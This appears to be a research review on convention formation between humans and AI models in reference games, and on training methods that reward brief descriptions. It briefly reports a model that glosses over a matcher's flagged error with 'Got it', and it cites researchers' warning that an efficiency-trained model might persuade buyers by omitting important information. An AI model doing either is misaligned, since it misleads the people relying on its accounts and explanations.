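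A matcher in an AI-human pair had to find one of two very similar baskets. The matcher told the model that two baskets fitted its description, asked several questions about a band below the rim, and placed the right one in rounds 1 and 2. In round 3 the model described a basket with a cat's head instead of this one. In round 4 it described a basket that the matcher had already placed. When the matcher pointed this out, the model replied "Got it" and treated the placement as correct. A human pair who struggled with the same two baskets later identified the right one as "the one we worked hard on last time".

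Zeng and colleagues found that AI directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after round 1, and they give this as one cause of the 15-point fall in accuracy in AI-human pairs. A matcher who reads about a cat's head and picks the basket that fits has understood the director, but the placement still counts as an error if it was another basket's turn. Part of the fall therefore comes from ordering errors rather than from descriptions that a partner can't follow. An experimenter could separate the two by scoring each choice twice, once against the target and once against the basket that the description fits best. Showing the director one target at a time would also make ordering errors less likely.

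### What people thought of their partners

After the last round, participants rated their partners on five-point scales. Directors rated the capability of human matchers at 4.69 and that of GPT-5.2 at 2.59. Matchers rated human directors at 4.81 and the model at 2.76. The lowest rating was 2.12, from matchers with an AI director judging whether the collaboration had improved. Matchers with a human director gave 4.88. On a scale from 0 for "definitely AI" to 100 for "definitely human", human partners averaged 77 and GPT-5.2 averaged 13.

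The ratings match the scores but aren't independent of them, because participants saw their result after every round. Most of those with an AI partner had also evidently noticed that it was an AI, so a low rating could reflect the conversation, the score or an opinion about AI in general. The free conversations are better evidence than the ratings. In them, some human matchers began by asking questions and then seemed to give up on their AI directors.

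### Follow-ups with one or two runs

Zeng and colleagues also tried AI-AI pairs with a simpler prompt, with more reasoning and with two different models, but ran each version only once or twice. Each of the 12 baskets is worth 8.3 percentage points, so most of the changes they report amount to one or two baskets. With medium reasoning, for example, GPT-5.2 placed 11, 11, 12 and 11 baskets correctly over four rounds. A pair with a constant 92% chance of placing each basket correctly would score 12 in more than a third of rounds and 10 or fewer in about a quarter, so scores can vary this much within a game even if the pair's ability doesn't change.

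There were too few runs to show that more reasoning does not produce common ground, although the researchers took the lack of steady improvement as a sign of this. Pairs who already have 11 baskets right also have little room to improve. The final scores are slight evidence that more reasoning helps. They were 11, 11 and 12 baskets at low, medium and high reasoning effort, against an average of 9.2 for the 18 pairs without reasoning.

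Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% whichever of them directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 8% and 63%. These gaps amount to more than one or two baskets, and they are consistent with copies of a model having an advantage over pairs of different models. But one early misunderstanding can lower the scores in all four rounds of a game, so establishing the difference would take many more games.

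### Tangrams and alternating roles

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) also compared human, AI and mixed pairs, but with tangrams and a simpler exchange. The director sent one description, the matcher chose one of ten figures, and both then saw the target and the choice. Partners swapped roles after every figure and went through the set five times. The model, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, received the same instructions as the 109 student participants, except for details of how to format its answers.

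Human pairs improved from 81% correct in the first round to 93% in the last, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to six. AI-AI pairs began at 56% and reached 86% in round 2 and 99% by round 4, but their descriptions barely shortened, from 58 words in the first round to 56 in the last. In the basket study, by contrast, AI-AI accuracy fell. The results probably differ because the models received different instructions and different records of earlier rounds. Mixed pairs began at 54% and reached only about 70%, with descriptions of around 30 words.

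Lexical overlap followed the same order. Jaccard overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs and from about 0.23 to 0.30 in mixed pairs, while AI-AI pairs ended with twice the overlap of human pairs. Some of the AI-AI overlap may come from two copies choosing the same words independently. A comparison with pseudo-pairs (turns from pairs who never spoke to each other) would show whether it does.

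The partners alternated as director, so a human directed half of the mixed pairs' turns and an AI directed the other half. We can therefore apply the sum from earlier by counting the mixed score twice. For AI-AI pairs, it predicts a score of 27% in round 1, but they scored 56%. In the last round it predicts 47%, but they scored 99%. The mixed pairs were thus at a disadvantage from the start, and the disadvantage grew as the other pairs learned from their earlier rounds.

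The researchers had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions by type. In human pairs, 68% were analogies such as "the ice skater" and 12% were geometric, describing the figure as an arrangement of shapes. In AI-AI pairs, only 5% of GPT-5's descriptions were pure analogies, while 38% were geometric and 57% mixed the two.

### A prompt to behave like a person

Geometric, wordy descriptions might be enough to put a human partner off. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues used a "humanlike" prompt to instruct GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 mixed pairs that used this prompt, 39 that used the original instructions and 32 human pairs.

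The prompt changed the model's style as intended. Mixed pairs now wrote descriptions about as long as those of human pairs, and 53% of the descriptions were analogies. These pairs were somewhat more accurate than pairs with the original instructions, but still clearly less accurate than human pairs. Their lexical overlap was also lower than that of human pairs, and not reliably higher than with the original instructions.

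The researchers had developed the prompt by watching AI-AI games and adjusting it until the descriptions looked human. In those games, accuracy and overlap were both very high, and a description of one figure that first mentioned a leaping dancer, a diamond head and a list of triangles could shrink to "leaping dancer". A developer who tested the prompt only on copies of the model would have concluded that it solved the problem.

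Of the participants paired with the AI with the humanlike prompt, 59% believed their partner was a person, compared with 12% for the AI with the original instructions and 84% for actual people. Participants rated the humanlike version above the original on every question, including how well it adapted and how much it used the pair's shared history, but below a human partner.

This also helps address the worry that people in mixed pairs may make less effort for a machine. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* cites an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people repaired fewer misunderstandings when they thought their partner was an AI. If reduced effort were the main problem, a model that most people took for human should have closed much of the gap. Comparing the participants who were fooled with those who weren't would test this more directly.

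### Do people and models see the figures differently?

Jones and colleagues think that partners need "shared interpretative biases", meaning that both tend to see a figure the same way. Where a person sees a dancer, GPT-5 may attend to a diamond above two triangles. Two people can both start from the dancer, and two copies of GPT-5 from the triangles, but a mixed pair has too little in common to start from. This would explain why both kinds of matched pair succeeded, and why mixed pairs still did worse after the prompt had changed the model's style. However, the researchers reached this explanation by ruling out others, and never measured how either partner saw the figures.

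**Weak vision** is a simpler explanation. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, gave six image-matching models directors' first descriptions of tangrams. The models picked the right figure 15% to 39% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people. The model in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, based on Gemma-3-12B, could not produce distinct descriptions of different tangrams until the researchers retrained the part that processes images. But these systems are much smaller than GPT-5. In *TangramPuzzle* (2026), GPT-5.2 did well at recognizing the outline that a set of tangram pieces forms, and Gemini 3 Pro made almost no errors.

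The AI-AI results also suggest that the models could tell the figures apart. GPT-5 could not have reached 99% with a copy of itself otherwise. With baskets, GPT-5.2 understood its own descriptions 92% of the time in round 1, and people understood them 85% of the time. Poelitz and colleagues found that the AI Workers in their puzzle made no errors when instructions were more specific than necessary, but chose wrongly 77% of the time when instructions were vague. The models could see the pieces, but had trouble when they had to infer more from the instructions.

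Vision may still explain part of the poor start with tangrams. Two copies of GPT-5 presumably see a figure in much the same way, but they understood each other's first descriptions only 56% of the time, so seeing alike was evidently not enough. They improved once they had feedback, which lets a matcher find a nearly identical earlier description and the figure that went with it. People are unlikely to remember 58 words well enough to do that, and they don't repeat themselves so exactly when they direct.

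**Long messages** could therefore have hurt the performance of the mixed pairs in the first tangram experiment, especially as people also wrote longer descriptions for the AI than for each other. But length isn't the whole problem, since the gap persisted in the second experiment, where the descriptions were as short as those in human pairs. People also did well in the first round with baskets despite long descriptions. The second experiment can't show how much length contributes, because the prompt changed length and style together.

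Short descriptions help only if they keep the words that a person needs. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), researchers trained a model to describe things to simulated listeners that imitated where people look. Human listeners then found the right object 80.0% of the time, up from 75.2%, while the average description length fell from 15.4 words to 4.0. GPT-5's humanlike prompt included an instruction to be brief but no comparable information about which words people find useful.

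**Ignoring whether a description worked** is another possible fault. A sensible director keeps a description that succeeded and changes one that failed. In the first tangram experiment, descriptions overlapped more with the previous one after a success than after a failure in every pairing except AI directors with human matchers. Similarly, AI directors in the basket study added new words to descriptions that had already worked.

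GPT-5 could evidently take success into account, because it did so when playing with copies of itself. With the humanlike prompt, it also did so in games with people, but the mixed pairs still lagged. The measure is imperfect because a figure that obviously looks like a dancer is both easy to match and likely to get the same description twice, so overlap would be higher after successes even if directors ignored them.

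The best explanation left for the remaining gap is that partners see the figures differently, but evidence from other tasks is divided. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models*, had models and people read the same transcripts of human tangram games and pick out the figures. According to the summary in Zeng and colleagues' June paper, the models improved quickly when they could read earlier descriptions of the same figure, but their mistakes had little in common with people's. Bingham, however, found a weak tendency for image-matching models to do worse on shapes that people find hard to name.

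Illion, Wang and Gabora (2026), in *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity*, asked people, ChatGPT and Gemini to invent words and draw an image for each. Other participants and the models then tried to match the words to the images. Each model did best on its own pairs, as would be expected if it associated words and images in its own way. But Gemini 3.0 also matched the human-made pairs more accurately than people did, and people did about equally well with human and AI pairs. The study was small, and the 25 people who did the matching were right only about 20% of the time, where guessing would give 10%, so a difference between human and AI pairs would have been hard to detect.

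A more direct test would ask the person and the model to name every figure separately before the game. An experimenter could then compare their names and follow each figure through the game. If Jones and colleagues are right, mixed pairs should have the most trouble with figures the partners named differently, even when both use short analogies.

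## Choosing what the model is told, remembers and is trained to do

Results differ on whether AI-AI pairs get better at the matching task. Zeng and colleagues found in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 pairs matching baskets became less accurate from round to round. Jones and colleagues found that GPT-5 pairs matching tangrams became almost perfect. Bingham describes another experiment, by Zhao and Conwell (2025), in which five models played six rounds with tangrams. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% correct, but AI-AI pairs did not settle on names in a comparable way.

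### The same baskets with two prompts

Researchers from the January basket study and the GPT-5 tangram study then worked together to explain the disagreement. In June 2026, Zeng and colleagues ran 40 AI-AI games with the baskets, ten for each combination of model (GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5) and prompt (one of two). Each game had five rounds, and the director and matcher kept their roles throughout. They preferred baskets to tangrams partly because tangrams tend to get figurative names, such as "the dancer", which are easy to shorten.

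The *implicit* prompt recreated the one from January. It instructed the director to be "concise but informative" and to favour short turns, but did not mention shortening descriptions over the rounds or reusing words. The *explicit* prompt adapted the "humanlike" prompt from the tangram study. It called for descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE", and for only one or two words once the pair had seen a basket a few times.

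The explicit prompt greatly reduced length. GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words per round with the implicit prompt and about 465 with the explicit one, a drop of 63%. GPT-5.5 pairs went from 710 words to about 173, a drop of 76%.

With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5's descriptions looked very much like human naming. Its descriptions of the 12 baskets fell from 59 words in round 1 to 33 in round 5, or from about five words per basket to fewer than three. It called baskets "rect picnic", "tall cylinder" and "bunny red eye". Lexical overlap reached 1.00, so the director had stopped adding new words, and accuracy was 97.5%.

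GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions, but its accuracy dropped to 92.5% in the last round. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it gave up some accuracy for brevity, since a name like "dark round basket" can fit more than one basket in a crowded set. The evidence for this is weak because ten games of 12 baskets make only 120 placements per round. The gap between 97.5% and 92.5% is six baskets, which one or two bad games could explain.

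With the implicit prompt, both models repeated words from earlier rounds but kept writing full descriptions and exchanging confirmations. Other parts of the prompt may explain some of this. The prompt encouraged the director to have each placement confirmed before moving on. It also required the director to list, before every message, the features that set the basket apart and the baskets the matcher might confuse with it. A director that has just listed these features is likely to mention them.

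Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts differed in their output format, required reasoning and rules for interaction, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference in length. To measure that instruction's effect, an experimenter would have to compare prompts that differ only in whether they include it.

### What the models could see of earlier rounds

The prompts can explain why some pairs used fewer words, but not why accuracy fell in January. In June, accuracy stayed high under both prompts, even when GPT-5.2 received the recreated January prompt.

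One likely reason is that the models in the June study had a better memory of earlier rounds. In January, the models received all the earlier messages but none of the earlier images, because the researchers reasoned that a person can no longer see the previous round's screen either. The June study instead followed Jones and colleagues, who had treated the model's input as its memory and so included anything a person might recall from an earlier round.

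The images matter because the baskets appear in a new order each round. Suppose a director describes the ninth basket in round 1 as a tall open cylinder. In round 2, a model with only the text can read that the "tall open cylinder" went into position 9, but it can't see which basket that was. It has to work out again which basket the words fit, whereas a person would probably remember the basket.

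In June, the models received an image of each past round, with correct placements marked in green and wrong ones in red, followed by the transcript. In the red positions, the director saw the correct basket and the matcher saw the one it had chosen instead. When a description came up again, the matcher could look up which basket it had chosen last time and whether that choice was right.

By round 5, the record covers 48 placements and the exact words that led to each, which is more than a person could remember. The January design gave the models less information from earlier rounds than a person would retain, and the June design probably gave them more. As with the tangrams, some of the high accuracy may come from the models looking up old answers.

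The January decline is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.2 cannot build on earlier rounds. A model without the earlier images may have been unable to connect the old descriptions to the baskets. The missing images could also explain why AI directors sometimes described baskets in the wrong order, since a director may have followed the old order in the transcript. In June, the text accompanying the images warned the models not to reuse old position numbers.

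Besides changing the memory, Zeng and colleagues corrected errors in their code and put the matcher's filled positions and remaining candidates into one image, where the January version had described the positions in text. No condition in either study isolates the cause of the decline. The January follow-ups had too few runs to identify it, although accuracy still fell from 100% to 75% with a simpler prompt. An experimenter could find out more by rerunning the June version with only the earlier images removed.

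Models can be wordy even when they have access to earlier images. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 pairs played a tangram game with a record of earlier messages and images. They succeeded in 95% of rounds but used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for human pairs in the original version of the game.

### Is shortening on command common ground?

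Zeng and colleagues argue that GPT-5.5's short names show compliance with a prompt, not common ground. Between people, a short name that both partners reuse is evidence that they have agreed on how to see an object. GPT-5.5 used short names because the prompt required them. When the prompt gave only the general principle of being concise but informative, the model did not infer that it could say less as the game went on.

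The timing supports their argument. GPT-5.5's descriptions averaged only about five words in round 1, before the matcher had accepted any of them, whereas the director in the 1986 experiment reached "the ice skater" only in round 4. A director who starts with "tall cylinder" assumes, before the pair has established anything, that the partner will see the basket the same way. A copy of the model probably will, but Zeng and colleagues warn that early short names may cause trouble for partners who see an object differently.

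A good reply to this argument is that people shorten their descriptions because talking takes effort, whereas models, as Jones and colleagues point out, have no such incentive. A model could write 40 words even if it could predict that its partner would understand "the rabbit", so its long descriptions do not show that it lacks common ground. An instruction to be brief might give it the incentive that people already have.

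The reply weakens any conclusion based on length alone. But it doesn't fully justify long descriptions from models, because the principle of least collaborative effort covers the work of both partners. A human matcher still has to read the 40 words, and a cooperative director would take that into account.

Models that do shorten their descriptions often change the words, and a lack of effort can't explain that either. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA. Each model described four similar photographs to a GPT-4 listener over six rounds. The researchers tried four sets of instructions, each more specific than the last.

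| Instructions to the speaker | Result |
|---|---|
| The rules of the game | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages in later rounds; the open models mostly repeated themselves |
| Give enough information and no more, and consider how much the listener still needs | GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages but kept introducing new words |
| Make messages shorter and shorter | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their messages but kept introducing new words |
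| Shorten messages and reuse words from earlier ones | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their messages and settled on stable wording |

To detect new words, Hua and Artzi devised the *word novelty rate*, which ignores words that the speaker drops:

word novelty rate = (content words added + content words replaced) ÷ content words in the previous description

When the director in the 1986 experiment went from "person ice skating, with two arms" to "ice skater", he dropped three content words and replaced "skating" with "skater". One replacement out of five content words gives a word novelty rate of 0.2, which correctly indicates that little changed. Lexical overlap for the same step was only one half. Like overlap, the word novelty rate has to be read together with length.

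Telling a model that words have a cost does not seem to be enough to make it brief. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that every token (a word or part of a word) had a cost, and that they should use a shorter message if it was enough. The models barely shortened their messages. A hint that the listener might need less information in later rounds made three of them briefer, but their wording was much less consistent than people's.

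In the explicit prompt of the June basket study, the director was also told that its messages would be sent at half a second per character while the partner waited. Since the same prompt included an instruction to use one or two words, we can't tell from the results whether GPT-5.5 responded to the delay or to the instruction. Keeping the delay and removing the instruction would test this. The evidence of common ground would be stronger if the director shortened a description only after the matcher had understood it, and expanded it again when the matcher became confused.

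### Changing the model during a game

Hua and Artzi doubt that prompts are the solution, because the only prompt that worked was specific to this game. Training might produce a more general habit. An early method, described in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), changed the model's weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output) while it played.

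The method treats adapting to a partner as an inference about how that person uses words:

P(*θ* | *D*, *Θ*) ∝ P(*D* | *θ*) × P(*θ* | *Θ*)

Here *θ* is the partner's way of using words, *D* is the partner's messages so far and the pictures they referred to, and *Θ* is the model's general knowledge of the language. The formula favours a *θ* that makes the partner's messages likely and stays close to ordinary usage. The model should learn that this person calls a certain picture "the sleepy one" without forgetting what "sleepy" usually means.

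The researchers used a small network that writes captions for photographs. After each turn, the program adjusted the network's weights to make the person's message a more likely caption for the correct picture and a less likely one for the other three. It also trained the network on phrases within the message, so that if "two men are sitting on a bench" had identified a picture, "two men" might be enough next time. To stop the network from forgetting, the program retrained it on earlier turns and penalized changes to its captions for unrelated pictures.

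The network then played as the listener with 57 people, each describing four similar photographs six times. Its accuracy rose from 37%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, to 93%. Hawkins and colleagues also gave the recorded messages to a copy whose weights stayed fixed. The copy never improved, so the gains didn't come just from people finding phrases that the original network understood. However, people might have described the photographs differently if they had played with the fixed copy, since it would have kept making mistakes. They seemed to shorten their messages only once the network's accuracy had begun to rise, as expected if they were responding to evidence that it understood them.

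Without the penalty for forgetting, learning one set of pictures reduced accuracy on others by 10%, compared with 2% with the penalty. Updating a large language model for every conversation also takes a lot of computation. Hua and Artzi therefore prefer models that adapt by using the conversation record, without changing their weights.

### Learning from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi trained models in advance to use the record in this way. They used a program that identifies phrases with the same referent to find examples in the scripts of 2,000 television episodes, where characters often mention a thing in full and then refer to it more briefly. In one script, the radio host Frasier mentions "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later says "the parade".

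The researchers turned each case into a *preference pair*, two versions of the same line, one of which the model should learn to prefer. In about 11,000 pairs, the line contained a later mention, and the preferred version used the short phrase from the script while the other repeated the long phrase. In another 10,000 or so, the line contained the first mention, and the model had to prefer the long phrase. These extra pairs are important because they teach the model to be brief only about things that have already come up. In contrast, the explicit prompt for the baskets asked for short descriptions from the start.

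The researchers trained the model in two stages. First, it learned to write a special marker before anything it mentioned again, and they penalized other changes to its output. Then they used the pairs to make the model more likely to produce the preferred versions and less likely to produce the others. A model trained only to imitate the preferred versions repeated its first description over and over in the test game, so learning which versions to avoid was also important.

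One study tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, both small open models, with a word game. The speaker had to describe one of four household items without using its name. For example, if the other items were a laundry basket, a cleaning bucket and a kitchen broom, the speaker might describe a dustpan as "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into". GPT-4o-mini played the listener, and each item came up six times.

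The original models did not become more efficient. After training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%, from 48 to 42. The trained models introduced fewer new words as the game went on, and their accuracy rose to nearly that of the original models. In one game, Gemma first described a bowl as a round, white thing bigger than the plates but smaller than the pot, and by the fourth round called it "the round thing". The models were trained only on television dialogue, so shortening messages carried over to an unfamiliar task.

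People's messages were still much shorter, at 17 characters in the last round, but this comparison makes people look better than they were. The researchers excluded 35.5% of the 200 games with human speakers because the speakers kept changing their descriptions, though the researchers suspected that some had misread the instructions. In a pilot with human listeners, 31% of speakers also kept changing their descriptions. A model that does this therefore behaves like a sizeable minority of people in this game. A report on such an experiment should give the results for all human pairs as well as for those who settled on names.

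### The document task

Hua and colleagues also tested whether the training worked in conversations closer to ordinary use. They took dialogues in which an agent answers a person's questions from an official document, on subjects such as vehicle registration or social security. In one, the user asks how big "our official registered dealer sign" has to be. The agent can answer with "your sign" or repeat the whole phrase.

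The researchers found 481 places where the human agent had referred to something more briefly than before. For each one, the model received the document and the conversation up to that point, often including the start of the agent's answer, and had to complete the answer. GPT-4o then judged which of two completions used shorter phrases for things mentioned earlier.

The trained Gemma won 121 comparisons with the original Gemma, lost 45 and tied 299. The trained Llama won 135 comparisons with the original Llama, lost 46 and tied 291. Against the human agents' answers, the trained Gemma won 109 times and lost 97, while the original won 88 and lost 130. Examples in the prompt helped Gemma much less than training did. They raised the share of comparisons with the human answers that it won or tied from 72% to 74%, while training raised it to 79%.

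The task measures brevity but not whether anyone understood. If the conversation had mentioned two signs, "your sign" could win the comparison and still leave the user unsure which one the agent meant. The word game tests understanding, but only with a model as the listener. Hua and colleagues also note that their models do not take the effort of communicating into account. The models learned to imitate how people talk, which may be the result of people saving effort.

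### Rewarding success and brevity together

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* describes a method that trains a model on cost directly. It needs no examples of people shortening their descriptions, because two models generate the training data by playing the matching game with four pictures. For the main experiments, both models were versions of Gemma 3. The training proceeds as follows:

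1. The speaker model writes four different descriptions of the target.
2. The listener model picks a picture for each description.
3. The program finds the shortest description that led to the right picture. It makes preference pairs in which this description beats every longer one and every one that failed.
4. The program adds one of the four descriptions, with the listener's choice, to the record of the game, and the models go on to the next target.
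5. After several hundred games, the researchers train the speaker on all the pairs.

In the notation used earlier for the game, where *c* is the target, *u* the message and *l* the listener's choice, let *u*\* be the shortest message that succeeded. The speaker learns to prefer *u*\* to another message *u* if:

|*u*| > |*u*\*| or *l* ≠ *c*

The bars stand for the number of words. If no description succeeds, the program makes no pairs for that turn.

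The trained model's descriptions get shorter over the rounds, even though this rule doesn't compare one round with another. Suppose that in round 1 a listener can't identify the figure from "skater" but can from "person ice skating with two arms out", so the rule selects the long description. By round 3, the record shows which figure the speaker meant by those words, so the listener may understand "skater" alone, and the rule then selects it over every longer description. As the record grows, the listener can understand more descriptions, and the shortest one that works tends to get shorter.

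A reward for success alone doesn't have this effect. If "skater" and a 20-word description both succeed, they earn the same reward. Training may even favour extra words, because a long description gives the listener more information and will often succeed where a short one fails. Repeating a long description that has already worked is also safe. When the researchers rewarded only success, the model reused its words, but its messages grew by 7% over a game.

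Rewarding brevity alone is no better. A speaker that calls every picture "thing" uses few words, but the listener has to guess. When models trained this way described photographs, a GPT-5-mini listener's accuracy was close to chance.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* provides independent evidence about rewarding success, though its models described each object only once. Training on the listener's success raised people's accuracy at picking out the object from 75.2% to 86.0%, but lengthened the descriptions from an average of 15.4 words to 18.1. With descriptions from human speakers, accuracy was 92.5% and the average length was 3.4 words.

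The gaze method rewards brevity indirectly. In one version, each word earned credit for how much closer it moved a simulated listener's gaze to the object, so words that did not help earned nothing. This version produced the four-word descriptions, but its accuracy was about the same as before training. The version that reached 80.0% accuracy used 9.5 words on average. In a closer analysis of 50 examples, the gaze-trained models' descriptions had fewer unnecessary words but were ambiguous more often. A short phrase has to identify the object by itself here, because the listener has no earlier rounds to draw on.

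### Trained models with human listeners

The success-and-cost model had trained only with another model, so the researchers then tested it with people. The test mattered because GPT-5's humanlike prompt had worked well between copies of a model but much less well with a human partner. Participants played 20 turns with four pictures, seeing each picture five times. With photographs, the model's messages became 41% shorter over the game and listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

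By the fourth repetition, listeners also responded 52% faster with photographs and 35% faster with tangrams. Some of this speedup would come from getting used to the pictures, but the researchers also compared speakers at the end of the game, when listeners knew the pictures equally well. Listeners responded faster to the success-and-cost model than to either the original model or the one trained only for success. The success-only model was more accurate but used longer messages.

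These results show that a model trained with a simulated partner can learn to direct people more efficiently. But the task was easier than the ones in which mixed pairs had failed. Listeners chose among four pictures, compared with ten in the tangram study and 18 in the basket study. They also saw the correct answer after every turn and could not ask questions. The model was always the director, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would adopt a name a person suggested.

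The definition of cost also counts words but not the consequences of a mistake, so a wrong click on a photograph counts the same as any other failure. The researchers warn that a model trained to be as efficient as possible might persuade someone to buy a product by leaving out important information. Where mistakes have serious consequences, a reward that puts this much weight on brevity could teach a model to stop explaining too soon.

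## Checking whether an agreed name belongs to the pair

A model trained for success and brevity uses short, stable names, but it might use the same names with anybody. Likewise, a human director may keep saying "the ice skater" out of habit or because the name seems obvious. In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, Brennan and Clark (1996) ran three experiments to find out how much a speaker's choice of name depends on the earlier conversation and on the partner.

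### When "shoe" would have been enough

Their method relies on names that are more specific than necessary. Directors described pictures of everyday objects from three sets of cards, A, B and C. In set A, a loafer was the only shoe, so the word "shoe" identified it. In set B, it appeared with other kinds of shoe, so directors had to say something like "loafer". In set C, it was the only shoe again. There, a director who chooses words only to tell the target apart from the other cards should go back to "shoe", but one following the earlier conversation might keep saying "loafer".

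In the first experiment, directors kept the needlessly specific term 52% of the time overall, 69% after four rounds with set B and 35% after one. *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts* (Ibarra and Tanenhaus, 2016) considers this weak evidence that names persist, because people often say more than the listener needs. But a general habit of saying too much would be as strong after one round as after four, so it can't explain why the figure roughly doubled. The directors' own practice could explain it, since they had said "loafer" more often after four rounds.

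In the second experiment, partners repeated a term 56% of the time, whereas different pairs used the same term only 10% of the time. The objects therefore did not have a single obvious name. Still, directors who repeated themselves and ignored their matchers would produce the same pattern.

To separate practice from agreement, Brennan and Clark gave some directors in the third experiment a new matcher after they had settled on the specific terms. These directors were less likely to keep the terms than directors who stayed with the same matcher. Practice alone can't explain this difference, because changing the matcher doesn't change what the director has already said.

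The choice of objects makes the result more informative. *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts*, a study of adults with autism, points out that the earlier work on speakers used familiar objects with known names, not tangrams. A newcomer may not understand a tangram's agreed name, such as "the ice skater", so a director has a practical reason to say more. But any English speaker who understands "shoe" will probably understand "loafer" too, so directors who dropped "loafer" for a new partner probably weren't trying to avoid confusion.

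### What a conceptual pact is

Brennan and Clark's explanation is that the partners had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners to think of an object in a certain way. They reach the pact by proposing and accepting descriptions, as in the collaborative model, and express it in the name they use for the object. Because the agreement is about how to see the object, the wording can change while the pact continues. A pair that goes from "the person ice skating" to "the ice skater" still has the same pact, but a change from "the ice skater" to "the one with two triangles" probably ends it.

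*Lexical entrainment* is the observable tendency of partners to reuse the same words. A pact is one possible cause, and *priming* is another. In priming, people reuse a word because they have just heard or said it and it comes to mind easily. Priming requires no agreement, and people can use a word primed by one partner when talking to another.

A *convention* is shared by a whole community. English speakers call a zebra a zebra whoever they are talking to, and will still do so next year. A pact holds only between the partners who made it, who can drop it at any time. Some papers on AI call any shortened, stable name a convention, so a reader has to check whether the researchers ever changed the partner.

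### Do listeners expect a name from a particular speaker?

Later experiments mostly studied listeners, tracking their eyes while they heard a description. If names belong to pairs, a familiar name should help listeners most when it comes from the speaker who established it with them. A new name for a familiar object should confuse them most when it comes from that same speaker, because a stranger who uses a new name is not breaking any agreement.

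*Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension* (Kronmüller and Barr, 2015) reviews experiments on this question, including one by Barr and Keysar (2002) in which listeners heard one speaker in person and another in recordings. Listeners found an object about 1,500 milliseconds sooner when they already knew a name for it. Their speed differed by only 50 milliseconds depending on which speaker had introduced the name, and that difference was not reliable. Barr and Keysar concluded that listeners used the names regardless of who had established them.

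Names that changed gave the opposite result. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan had two speakers take turns in the room, so listeners had no reason to think that one speaker knew the names the other had used. Listeners first settled on names such as "the shiny cylinder" with one speaker. They later took about 286 milliseconds longer to find an object when that speaker used a different name for it than when the other speaker did. When the name stayed the same, Metzing and Brennan found no effect of the speaker either.

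In 2009, Sarah Brown-Schmidt found that listeners in live conversation looked at the right object sooner when the speaker who had established a name repeated it. The advantage disappeared when new listeners heard recordings of the same speakers. Brennan and Hanna likewise argue in *Partner-Specific Adaptation in Dialog* (2009) that live conversation matters, since people can only establish a name together if both can respond. Kronmüller and Barr are less convinced, because Brown-Schmidt had cut the listener's half out of the recordings, which may have made them harder to follow, and because in other experiments the speaker mattered even with recorded speech.

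To settle the matter, Kronmüller and Barr pooled the data from ten experiments. They found both speaker effects, but at different times. A repeated name helped listeners more when it came from the original speaker, and this advantage peaked about 450 milliseconds after the description began and was no longer reliable by 700. Listeners were also more confused when the original speaker, rather than a new one, changed the name. That effect became reliable only at 800 milliseconds and then lasted. Single experiments could easily have missed effects this small or brief.

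They also estimated how much of the benefit of an established name depends on the speaker. Let *S* be the advantage of a kept name over a changed one when the same speaker is talking, and *D* the same advantage with a different speaker. Their index of partner-specificity is:

2*S* / (*S* + *D*) − 1

The index is 0 if the advantage is equally large with both speakers, and 1 if it exists only with the original one. It varied between 0.44 and 0.67 over the course of listening, with a mean of 0.55. At that mean, *S* is about 3.4 times as large as *D*. So it mattered a good deal to listeners who was speaking, but an established name still affected them when the speaker had not helped establish it.

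### Memory for a voice, or knowledge of an agreement?

Even the part that depends on the speaker may not come from an agreement. Hearing the same voice say the same words can remind a listener of the object that went with them. This is a form of priming in which the speaker is one of the cues, and it doesn't require the listener to think about what the speaker knows. Kronmüller and Barr favour this explanation for the early effect, partly because it fades so quickly. The early effect also seemed to persist when listeners had to remember a string of digits, whereas the late effect of a changed name became much weaker or later. Kronmüller and Barr suggest that listeners first react to any changed name and then make an effort to recover by using what they know about the speaker.

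An experiment by Barr and colleagues (2014) tested whether listeners rely on the speaker's voice or on common ground when they interpret a name. Listeners heard a name such as "Kevin" and had to find the person it referred to. They were faster when a friend said the name than when a stranger did, as both explanations predict. But they were just as fast when the friend was only quoting someone who did not share that acquaintance. Listeners relying on common ground should have been slower in that case, because the message was not the friend's own.

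Shintel and Keysar (2007) gave all listeners the same knowledge of the names and varied only whether the speaker knew they had it. Some listeners watched a video of the naming by themselves, while others watched it with the speaker or took part in the task. When the speaker changed a name, all the listeners were delayed by about the same amount. On the pact account, the delay should have been longer for listeners who shared mutual knowledge of the name with the speaker.

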